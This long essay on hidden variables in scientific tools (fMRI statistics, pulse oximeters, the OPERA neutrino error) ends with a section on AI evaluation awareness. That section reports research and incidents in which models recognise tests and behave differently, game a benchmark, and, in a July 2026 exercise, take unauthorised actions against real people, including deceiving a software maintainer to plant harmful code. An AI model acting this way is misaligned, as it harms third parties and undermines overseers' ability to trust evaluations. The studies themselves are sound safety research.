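Many of those studies may still be right. A large cluster with a very small p-value would probably remain significant in a better analysis, but one that was barely significant might not. When Eklund and his colleagues reanalysed a real experiment on words and objects, the p-value of one cluster rose from 0.018 to 0.249. Few laboratories had kept and shared the data needed for such a check, so nobody can say how many of the published findings were false.

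The 70 per cent figure also caused confusion. The Transmitter's *Reckless report exaggerates flaws in brain scan software* described it as the share of positive fMRI findings that were false. It was actually the share of analyses with no real effect that produced at least one false cluster under the worst settings. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how often researchers study effects that exist.

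Nichols estimated that another 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple tests at all, the mistake that the salmon study illustrated. The mistake has become much less common. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 95.6 per cent of 388 papers from 2017 reported corrected results.

### Why the test came so late

fMRI was more than 20 years old when this null test appeared. Scanning hundreds of people is expensive, so developers had mostly checked their methods on simulated data. A simulation that generates noise from the Gaussian formula will agree with software that assumes the same formula, however wrong the formula is for real brains.

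A null test on this scale needed scans from many laboratories, and researchers were slow to share them. Discover's *the perils of sharing brain scans* quotes the founders of an early archive, who were surprised by their colleagues' "negative and hostile response". The archive held only about 100 studies when its funding ended in 2006. Eklund's team used a later collection, the 1000 Functional Connectomes Project, described in 2010.

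Researchers who study brain structure had already advised against cluster tests around 2000, because smoothness varies across the brain, but fMRI researchers hardly looked into whether the same was true of their scans. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues found long-range correlations even in scans of a phantom, an inanimate object for testing scanners. Eklund and his colleagues had also run a null test on 1,484 resting scans, one person at a time, and found false-positive rates of up to 70 per cent in SPM. Discover's *Cluster Failure* notes that their earlier papers attracted little attention, and suggests that the 2016 paper attracted more because of its more prestigious journal and the alarming figure of 40,000.

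### Head movement and the connections between regions

Many researchers use fMRI to study how brain regions work together. They scan people at rest and calculate how closely the signals from two regions rise and fall together, which they call functional connectivity. They group regions with strongly correlated signals into networks. One example is the default network, whose regions are widely separated in the brain.

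If the head shifts by even half a voxel, each voxel records a mixture of signal from two parts of the brain. Nearby voxels tend to change together when this happens, which raises the correlation between them and makes distant regions look less connected by comparison. Researchers had known since at least 1996 that movement affects scans of people doing tasks. The standard software realigned the images and subtracted signals that followed the estimated movement. But *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact* (2016) points out that for 16 years after the discovery of resting connectivity, nobody explored how movement affected it. Then three groups published on it almost simultaneously in early 2012.

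Van Dijk, Sabuncu and Buckner (2012), in *The influence of head motion on intrinsic functional connectivity MRI*, studied 1,000 healthy young adults whose heads were restrained with a pillow and padded clamps. After the usual corrections, they sorted the people into ten groups by how much they had moved. The head moved by an average of 0.044 millimetres between successive images in the fifth group and 0.048 in the sixth. A map of the difference in connectivity between these two groups looked like the default network, and someone who didn't know how the groups were chosen could have mistaken it for a real difference between brains.

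Movement weakened the connections within the default network but slightly strengthened the link between the left and right motor regions. Researchers sometimes used the motor link as a control. If patients had weaker connections within the default network but a normal motor link, the disease seemed to have affected the default network in particular. But the same result could appear if patients moved more than healthy people.

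The problem was most serious for research on children, who move more than adults. Several studies had reported that as children grow up, connections between nearby brain regions weaken and connections between distant ones strengthen. Jonathan Power and colleagues, in *Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks* (2012), showed that head movement produces the same contrast by making short connections appear stronger and long ones weaker. They compared results from the same scans before and after removing the images recorded around each movement. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between restless and still people, whose brains might really differ. The finding also led them to modify their own earlier conclusions about brain development.

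*Removing motion and physiological artifacts from intrinsic BOLD fluctuations* goes further, stating that researchers now attribute an earlier finding about brain maturation to movement rather than to real differences. That is too sweeping if it means that connectivity does not change with age. *Impact of in-scanner head motion on multiple measures of functional connectivity*, by the third group (Satterthwaite, Wolf and colleagues, 2012), found that connections within networks still grew stronger with age after accounting for movement, although the effect was substantially weaker.

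The evidence for the networks themselves also held up. In Van Dijk and colleagues' data, the correlation between movement and the strength of the default network was −0.18, so movement accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in strength between people (0.18² ≈ 0.03). A bias of that size can still create a false difference between groups if one group consistently moves more. Some researchers now check for it directly. *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*, for example, calculates how closely the strength of each connection followed the amount each person moved.

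## What exposed the historical gaps, and how far the record can be trusted

The error in brain-imaging statistics lasted about 16 years after the first warnings, and the mismatch between plate counts and microscope counts lasted most of a century. The table compares the five cases. Each duration runs from the first recorded signal until most specialists accepted the correction, and both dates are rough. The lead case is the hardest to date because chemists, physicians and regulators accepted the correction at different times.

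| Standard tool | Hidden variable | How it stayed hidden | First signal | Years until acceptance | Who found it | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheid distance curve | Two kinds of Cepheid | Telescopes could not detect the fainter variable stars | 1931: Andromeda's star clusters looked too faint, and the universe too young | About 20 | Baade, while sorting stars into populations | Variable stars that were missing in Andromeda and unexpectedly faint in the Small Magellanic Cloud |
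| Culture plate | Microbes that do not grow on it | The plate showed only part of the population | 1898: microscope counts exceeded plate counts | About 90 | Winterberg and others saw the mismatch; Pace's group found a way to identify the missing microbes | Gene sequences from microbes nobody had grown |
| Lead analysis | Stray lead in laboratories and in "unexposed" people | Contaminated blanks and comparison groups | Late 1940s: too much lead in a crystal of known age | About 30 | Patterson, while learning to date rocks | Clean rooms, and the fall in children's blood lead as leaded petrol disappeared |
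| Mice housed at 20–24°C | Cold stress | Nearly every laboratory used the same temperature | 2009: mice lacking one gene got fat only in warm rooms | Incomplete after 17 | Physiologists and cancer immunologists | Experiments at two temperatures, though the best temperature is still in dispute |
| fMRI cluster tests | Noise that stays correlated over long distances | The software assumed the wrong noise | About 2000: specialists in brain structure warned against cluster tests | About 16 | Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, while testing the software | Three million analyses with nothing to find |

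### What each kind of signal could reveal

Winterberg's microscope counts and Öpik's distance to Andromeda came from independent methods, and both disagreed with the standard tool's results decades before the correction. But when two methods disagree, either could be wrong, and people in both fields had reasons to doubt the one they did not normally use. In microbiology, the argument progressed only when gene sequencing identified the extra cells seen under the microscope.

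An impossible implication is harder to dismiss. Cosmologists knew from the age paradox that something was wrong, but the error could have been in any of the many steps from a star's period to the age of the universe. Patterson also got an impossible answer from his crystal, but it depended on so few steps that he soon suspected his own laboratory.

A failed null test shows a problem with the tool, because the researcher knows in advance that the right answer is nothing. Some critics of Eklund's test objected that a resting brain isn't really "nothing", but the team could check that. A null test is reliable only if the test material is in fact empty. A chemist's blank is also a null test, and lead in the supposedly pure water spoiled it.

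When results fail to carry over to new conditions, researchers tend to find out late, and the failure can harm people, as in the trial of the antibody TGN1412. The cause is also hard to isolate, because human volunteers differ from laboratory animals in many ways. The mouse researchers learned more by changing only the temperature, but they could do that only once they suspected that temperature mattered.

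People acted soonest when they already knew the right answer and had few innocent explanations for a wrong one. Patterson started looking for contamination almost at once, and AFNI's developers had published a better noise formula by the year after *Cluster failure*. Signals went unresolved for longer when they were easy to explain away, for example by dead cells, or by star clusters that might simply differ from one galaxy to another. Working on a different problem also helped, because a researcher who trusts a tool has little reason to spend years testing it. Neither Baade nor Patterson set out to check the tool he ended up correcting.

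### Thirty years of warnings about pulse oximeters

Sometimes specialists publish a clear signal and very little happens. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually for the finger, that estimates what percentage of the haemoglobin in arterial blood is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less of the red light and more of the infrared. Arteries swell with each heartbeat, so the device treats the pulsing part of the signal as arterial blood and calculates

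R = (pulsing red / steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

It then converts R into a percentage, using a curve the manufacturer obtained by testing volunteers. Skin colour affects the readings of some devices, although engineers could reasonably expect it not to, because skin pigment does not pulse and dividing by the steady light should cancel it out. Researchers do not fully understand why skin colour matters, according to *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025), a comment for the advocacy group Public Citizen. If most of the volunteers have light skin, the curve will also include any effect of light skin.

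Hospitals have always been able to check oximeters independently by drawing blood from an artery and analysing it. In *Skin color and ear oximetry* (1989), two oximeters gave no reading or a warning message in 18 and 15 per cent of patients with the darkest skin, compared with 1 per cent of others. The next year Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported that, in patients on ventilators, the oximeter was wrong by more than 4 percentage points in 27 per cent of readings from Black patients and 11 per cent from white patients. For *Reliability of noninvasive oximetry in black subjects during exercise and hypoxia* (1991), Zeballos and Weisman tested 33 young Black men on exercise bicycles while they breathed gas that simulated altitudes of up to 4,000 metres.

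The problem drew wide attention only in 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes. Among readings between 92 and 96 per cent, which would reassure many doctors, they counted how often the blood sample showed less than 88 per cent. At their hospital this happened in 11.7 per cent of cases for Black patients and 3.6 per cent for white patients. In data from 178 other hospitals the rates were 17.0 and 6.2 per cent.

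The timing helped, since doctors were using oximeters to decide which Covid-19 patients needed oxygen. Counting missed cases of low oxygen probably helped too, because an average error of a point or two sounds negligible even though it can greatly increase the number of missed cases near a treatment threshold. The study had weaknesses, because a patient's oxygen can change in ten minutes and race is a crude stand-in for skin colour. A 2024 meta-analysis, which Abrams summarises, pooled 732,505 paired measurements and found that Black patients were 67 per cent more likely than white patients to have low oxygen that the device missed, well short of the threefold difference in Michigan. The meta-analysis itself, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found the evidence on harm to patients insufficient for firm conclusions.

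The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already knew about the problem. The minutes of the FDA's *Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel Meeting* (2024) record an official explaining that the agency had recommended testing on diverse skin colours in 2013, and that the study of Black intensive-care patients prompted further research and action. The 2013 guidance asked for at least ten volunteers, of whom at least two should have darkly pigmented skin, as MedTech Dive reports. It judged accuracy by the root-mean-square error, which one gets by squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The limit was 3 percentage points for everyone together. Suppose that a device is typically wrong by 2 points on eight light-skinned volunteers and by 5 points on two dark-skinned ones:

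√((8 × 2² + 2 × 5²) / 10) = √8.2 ≈ 2.9

The pulse oximeter passes, and the recommendation in the FDA guidance was also voluntary. Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters skin tone bias* describes a search of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25 per cent of those since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1 per cent before the guidance.

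The FDA issued a safety warning in February 2021 and, after two expert panels, drafted new guidance in January 2025. The draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends at least 150 volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and a direct comparison of errors between light and dark skin. It leaves out the "wellness" devices that many people buy for themselves, which Undark considers a serious gap. The FDA has not finalized the guidance, so the 2013 recommendations still apply, 36 years after Jubran and Tobin's report. The agency's plans for fiscal 2026 listed the subject only as "under construction", and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the guidance is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027.

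Whether a pulse oximeter passes depends heavily on the standard a regulator chooses. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 devices on healthy adults whose oxygen was lowered under controlled conditions. Twenty-two met the 2013 criterion, but only one met the criteria the researchers expected from the FDA. Those expected criteria did not perfectly match the final draft, and more devices passed when the groups were larger than 24 people. For 18 devices, the result could depend on which volunteers the analysis included. Eleven of the 34 read higher on dark skin than on light.

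BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones* reports a British study of 903 intensive-care patients and five models that the National Health Service had supplied for home use. All five read higher on darker skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points on average. The two studies tested different devices, and intensive-care patients often have poor circulation, which also disturbs the reading, so both results may be right. The error can also affect other diagnoses. Sleep clinics use oximeters to judge how serious interrupted breathing is, and Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that scoring based on oxygen readings detected about 20 per cent fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones.

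By 1990, anyone who read the relevant journals could have known that skin colour affected pulse oximeter readings. But most doctors still interpreted the readings the same way for every patient, so the blind spot persisted in practice.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 physicists on OPERA, an experiment in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy, announced a result that contradicted a century of physics. They were timing neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, on a 730-kilometre journey from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Light would need about 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos appeared to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds too soon. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the physicists put the uncertainty from possible faults in their method at 7.4. Together these give

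√(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds

so the effect was six times the uncertainty, which is more than particle physicists usually demand for a discovery.

An observation from 1987 conflicted with OPERA's result. That year, astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light-years away, and its neutrinos reached Earth only hours before its light. At the speed OPERA had measured, they should have arrived about four years before the light. This was strong but not conclusive evidence against the result, because those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, and a neutrino's speed might conceivably depend on its energy. Later in 2011, the OPERA team repeated the measurement with short, well-separated bursts of neutrinos and got nearly the same answer.

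The repetition could not have exposed the fault, because the team used the same clock. The time signal came from a GPS receiver on the surface through an 8.3-kilometre optical cable that was not plugged in properly. According to *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013), the bad connection delayed the signal by 73 nanoseconds. OPERA's clock therefore ran late and recorded too early a time for every arrival. A second timing fault partly offset the first.

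A neighbouring detector called LVD provided an independent check. About two muons a week, particles from cosmic rays, flew almost horizontally through both detectors, and physicists could compare the times at which each detector recorded them, using years of data. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) recounts that the two clocks drifted apart in the middle of 2008 and stayed about 73 nanoseconds apart until the end of 2011, when the OPERA team fixed the cable. A third experiment, ICARUS, timed seven neutrinos from the same beam and found them travelling at the speed of light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reports that OPERA's own repeat in May 2012 found a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds from light's travel time, well within the uncertainty.

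In 1952 the awkward observations were right and the accepted tool was wrong, but in 2011 the reverse was true. Nobody could have told the two cases apart by the size of the discrepancy. Most surprising results probably have mundane causes, such as a loose plug, which makes it easier to understand why Mineur averaged away the difference between his two zero points and why Hubble and Baade stopped arguing about the star clusters.

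### Error bars that are too small

If measurement errors followed a bell curve and scientists estimated their size correctly, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey (2016) tested this in *Not Normal*, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories in fields such as chemistry and toxicology. Differences that large were up to 100,000 times as common as expected, or as many as about one in 17 comparisons.

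The differences fitted a family of curves called Student's t, in which the probability of a difference x is proportional to

(1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν + 1)/2)

When ν is large, the distribution is close to a bell curve. As ν falls, the tails get fatter, and at ν = 1 it becomes the Cauchy distribution, in which about one value in eight lies more than five units from the center. Many of Bailey's data sets were close to the Cauchy distribution. Medical researchers generally judged their uncertainties about as well as physicists did. *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics* (2007) reached a similar conclusion from measurements of particle lifetimes. Physicists have measured the lifetime of each of the longest-known particles about twenty times.

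Both studies mainly compare measurements with one another, so they would miss an error that all the measurements shared. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff avoided this problem by comparing old values of physical constants with later, much more precise ones. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their uncertainty. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence on the speed of light and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so he was wrong by four times the error he had allowed. Several measurements from the preceding years had agreed to within about 10 kilometres per second, and all of them were too low.

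Experimenters may have looked hard for mistakes when a result differed from the accepted value and stopped looking when it agreed. Errors like Birge's also have a simpler cause. Scientists estimate uncertainty by listing possible sources of error and judging the size of each, so they leave out any source that nobody has thought of. OPERA's uncertainty estimate of 7.4 nanoseconds, for example, did not account for a badly connected cable. Henrion and Fischhoff compared old estimates with later, better values, so their method works only for errors that somebody has since corrected.

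### Arguing from past gaps to present ones

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, built a general argument on failures of this kind in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory by eliminating its rivals, which is sound only if the right theory is among those they have considered. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and were later taken seriously or accepted. He inferred that present scientists are probably missing such alternatives too.

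One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin, who proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and shape the offspring. According to Stanford, it never occurred to Darwin that parent and child might be alike because both had grown from the same hereditary material, with the parent's body contributing nothing.

Suppose a scientist gives one theory a 60 per cent chance of being right and its only known rival 30 per cent, and reserves 10 per cent for ideas nobody has had. An experiment then rules out the rival but fits the surviving theory and the unconceived ideas equally well. The surviving theory's chance rises to 60/70, or about 86 per cent, whereas a scientist who had reserved nothing would now be certain of it. How confident the scientist should be after the experiment therefore depends on how much to reserve, which the experiment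 doesn't determine. Stanford argues from the history of science that the reserve should be large.

Critics have disputed the inference from past gaps to present ones. Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out that science has grown exponentially, so the famous failures come from a period when few people were doing it. If scientific output doubles every 20 years, seven-eighths of all scientific work was done in the last 60. Michael Devitt argued that methods improve, so later scientists are better at finding alternative theories. Anjan Chakravartty accepted that scientists miss alternatives but doubted that this does much harm, since the parts responsible for a theory's success may survive when the theory changes. Stanford has replied that modern science may have become worse at exploring alternatives, because peer review and competition for grants favour safe projects.

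Stanford was writing about theories, and a blind spot in a tool is a more modest failure, but we can still test the objections against it. Fahrbach's is weak here, because the problems with mouse housing and fMRI came to light after 2000, in large, well-funded fields with modern statistics. Devitt's is stronger, since better tools exposed the errors in all five cases, even if some took decades to arrive. Chakravartty's fits the Cepheids, because Leavitt's relation and the expanding universe both survived Baade's correction. But the earlier estimate of the age of the universe, which mattered to geologists, was wrong, and Kehoe's natural level of lead in the blood did not survive at all.

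A more awkward problem is that historians can count only the blind spots somebody has found. If scientists have so far discovered a fraction q of all those that exist, then

discovered = q × total

and nobody knows q. Five discovered cases are compatible with a total of six or of six hundred. The lengths of time in the table are biased too, because a blind spot that has lasted 150 years and is still going cannot appear there. So are the types of signal. Gaps that a microscope or a warm cage can expose are over-represented, and those that no existing method could expose are missing.

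The record can also make blind spots look more common than they are. People retell the Cepheid and lead stories because the errors were large and the endings satisfying, but they rarely write about instruments that turned out to be fine. Without a count of the tools that scientists tested thoroughly and found sound, we can't use the five cases to estimate the chance that a particular tool has a hidden flaw. The cases do show that careful fields can be wrong for decades despite many confirmations. That is enough reason to test an important tool when the test takes little effort, but not to presume that the tool is faulty.

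Software engineers estimate how many bugs they have missed using a method ecologists developed to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Two teams search separately. Suppose one finds 20 bugs, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's bugs. Assuming it also found half of all the bugs, the total is about 15 × 2 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. The estimate depends on the two searches being independent. If both teams use the same tool, they will tend to find and miss the same bugs, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

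## Behavioural tests and models that recognise a test

The organisations that check AI models before release may all miss the same faults, because nearly all of them rely on evaluations and assume that a model's behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour in use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, have safety policies that tie decisions about releasing and safeguarding a model to risk thresholds. *Evaluation Awareness*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS, notes that evaluations inform those thresholds.

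The possible hidden variable is whether the model believes it is in a test. ("Believes" means only that the model has picked up this information and that it can affect the output.) If a model recognises every test, the variable has the same value in all of them, as temperature does in most mouse rooms, so comparing evaluations will not reveal its effect. Researchers have published a good deal about the ability to tell a test from real use, which they call evaluation awareness, so it has not been overlooked. But publication may not be enough to change practice, since published warnings about pulse oximeters changed little for thirty years.

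The possible damage depends on how often models recognise tests. Suppose that a model recognises a share a of its tests and misbehaves in a share s of those, and that it misbehaves in a share u of the tests it takes for real use. Then

misbehaviour in tests = a × s + (1 − a) × u

If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, s is zero. If it also never mistakes real use for a test, it misbehaves in real use at the rate u, which is 1/(1 − a) times the rate in tests. Occasional recognition is therefore a modest problem, but near-perfect recognition would make a test almost useless. The true rate is twice the measured one when the model recognises half of its tests, and 100 times the measured one when it recognises 99 per cent.

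### Asking a model whether it is looking at a test

One way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. They wrote 20 closed questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to find the combination of up to five that worked best for each model. A transcript's score is the share of the chosen questions on which the model's answer amounts to "test".

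They summarise the results with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three test transcripts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the test transcript scores higher in five of the six possible test-real pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

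The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best. For each of the three big companies, the newest model tested scored highest. All three have released stronger models since.

Part of this performance may come from cues that have little to do with testing. Chats made up 76 per cent of the test transcripts but only 56 per cent of the real ones, and the rest were sessions in which a model worked as an agent. A judge that simply called every chat a test and every agent session real would score

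0.5 + (0.76 − 0.56) / 2 = 0.60

The models did much better than that, so they must have used other cues too. But the result only shows how well they can recognise a test when asked. Asking suggests the idea to them, so the result doesn't show how often they would consider it unprompted in the middle of a task.

The choice of questions also affects a model's score. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set like this can lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of their 12 models.

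### Which model wrote the transcript

Li and colleagues also found that the measurement was affected by which model wrote the transcript. Transcripts of real use come from whatever models people were using, and researchers had assumed that the mix did not affect the results. To test this, they had each of six models judge about 50 real coding sessions written by each of the six. Since all the sessions came from real use, the score should not have depended on which model wrote them.

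All six judges found the sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Claude's sessions had an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for those from OpenAI's GPT models and 0.60 for those from Google's Gemini models. The judges showed little preference for sessions from their own model family. Differences between author models explained 11.25 per cent of the variance in scores. A further analysis attributed most of this effect to the author models' style and less to the tasks their users had set.

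The 11.25 per cent applies to real transcripts and to two questions, so it does not mean that a ninth of a model's AUROC is spurious. But if most of the real transcripts in a benchmark come from Claude, they look natural and are easy to separate from the tests, so a judge will get a higher AUROC than it would with Gemini's transcripts. Two research groups that collected different mixtures could therefore disagree about which model is better at recognising tests.

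As a remedy, Li and colleagues tried deleting up to nine messages from the end of each real conversation and having the model under test write replacements, but the original author still explained 8.4 to 11.3 per cent of the variance. They recommend using real transcripts from the same family of models as the judge. When there are none, as with a model nobody has used yet, they suggest a statistical correction, which brought the results closer to those from same-family transcripts.

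### Recognition that leaves no trace in the text

Developers more often measure recognition by searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This detects recognition that arises without prompting, but misses any that the model doesn't write down.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal activity of six open-weight models with their text. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers then applied the probe to other prompts, taken from real conversations and from MASK, a test of honesty. In each model's best layer, the probe separated these two groups with an AUROC above 0.7.

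The models hardly ever mentioned the difference. A model grader checked 3,000 responses to MASK prompts from each model and found no sign that the model had recognised the test in at least 93.9 per cent of them, and in 99.8 per cent for one model. The grader was told to choose the lower category when in doubt, so it may have missed some hints, but probably not enough to change this result.

The internal evidence is weaker than the textual evidence. Picking the best layer overstates the probe's performance, which was worse than chance at some layers. The probe may also have responded to differences in subject and style between honesty-test questions and ordinary conversations. It could not predict which responses would mention a test. The correlation between its scores and these mentions was never stronger than 0.19, and for most of the models a randomly chosen direction did at least as well.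 Still, when the researchers shifted the internal activity of four of the models towards the "evaluator" side, mentions of testing became more common, so the probe had found something connected with recognition.

A fall in mentions is therefore ambiguous. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0 per cent with Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent with Opus 4.6. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. From the mentions alone, the newer model would have seemed easier to test.

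Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case in which the right answer was known. They trained an open-weight model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. Without further instructions, the model added the symbol to about 90 per cent of the questions in two standard quizzes but to almost none of the prompts in several tests of harmful behaviour. This suggests that a model can be very good at recognising quiz questions as tests and still miss other kinds of test. They tried three kinds of interpretability method, and none reliably predicted from the model's internal activity whether it would add the symbol.

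### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and behave the same anyway. Donnelly and colleagues summarise the evidence for and against recognition changing behaviour. Knecht and colleagues inserted remarks about testing into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and the answers changed only slightly or not at all. Schoen and colleagues made similar edits, which did change how often models took covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mention a test often behave more safely, but this is only a correlation. When a scenario is obviously staged, the right behaviour may also be obvious.

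These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a model's remarks about testing from its internal recognition of a test. Deleting a remark may leave the recognition intact, and inserting one may not create it. Small effects from editing the text therefore don't show that recognition has small effects. Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with testing. According to Longterm Wiki, doing this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to between 1 and 9 per cent. But suppression can also damage a model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues, for instance, got empty responses from one model when they altered its internal activity too strongly.

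In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared evaluations with real use more directly. They looked at how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and compared similar decisions in the two settings. All six models did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what we would expect if they behaved well only when someone was checking. One possible reason is that evaluations are harder, since developers often select difficult prompts for them, although Hsu and Arnesen tried to make the two sets of decisions comparable.

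They also varied what the models were told. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its performance substantially if the description was correct and worsened it if the description was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. So the hidden variable may be a model's belief about the purpose of a test, more than its belief that it is being tested.

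*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal experiment from November 2026 that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. Because the line revealed both that the task was a test and what the test measured, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of peralice's other staged tasks, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws.

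Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside organisation declined to assess the alignment of one of Anthropic's models because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### The July 2026 incident

A model can also mistake something real for part of a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which seven AI models tried to find protected information on a simulated computer network. AISI had given them access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, because it wanted to measure the most they could do.

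On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and shut down the exercise within about an hour. In 10 of the 122 runs, models had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, faulty instructions had given the model the impression that the exercise had no permitted solution, but it also misbehaved in some runs where it had the information it needed.

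Mythos 5 had often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. If this belief had caused its behaviour, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this at AISI by returning to a point just before the attack. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue, and a simulator produced the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

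They also questioned the model separately about the same situation. With about four added statements, it began to answer, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it still continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 added statements. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples. The added statements had changed the model's answers about the maintainer but not its actions, so the belief that the maintainer was simulated probably wasn't the main cause. But these re-runs were also simulations, and the model may sometimes have noticed.

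The model's arguments were also one-sided. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Unbiased mistakes would presumably have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think it probably served to justify finishing the task.

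Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about four other incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic first reported that the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

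Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. One reason, simpler than evaluation awareness, was that the company had never tried a security exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

### Why newer models behaved better

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. They also looked for the main reason each model gave in the runs where it did not try.

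| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted |
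| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or not permitted |
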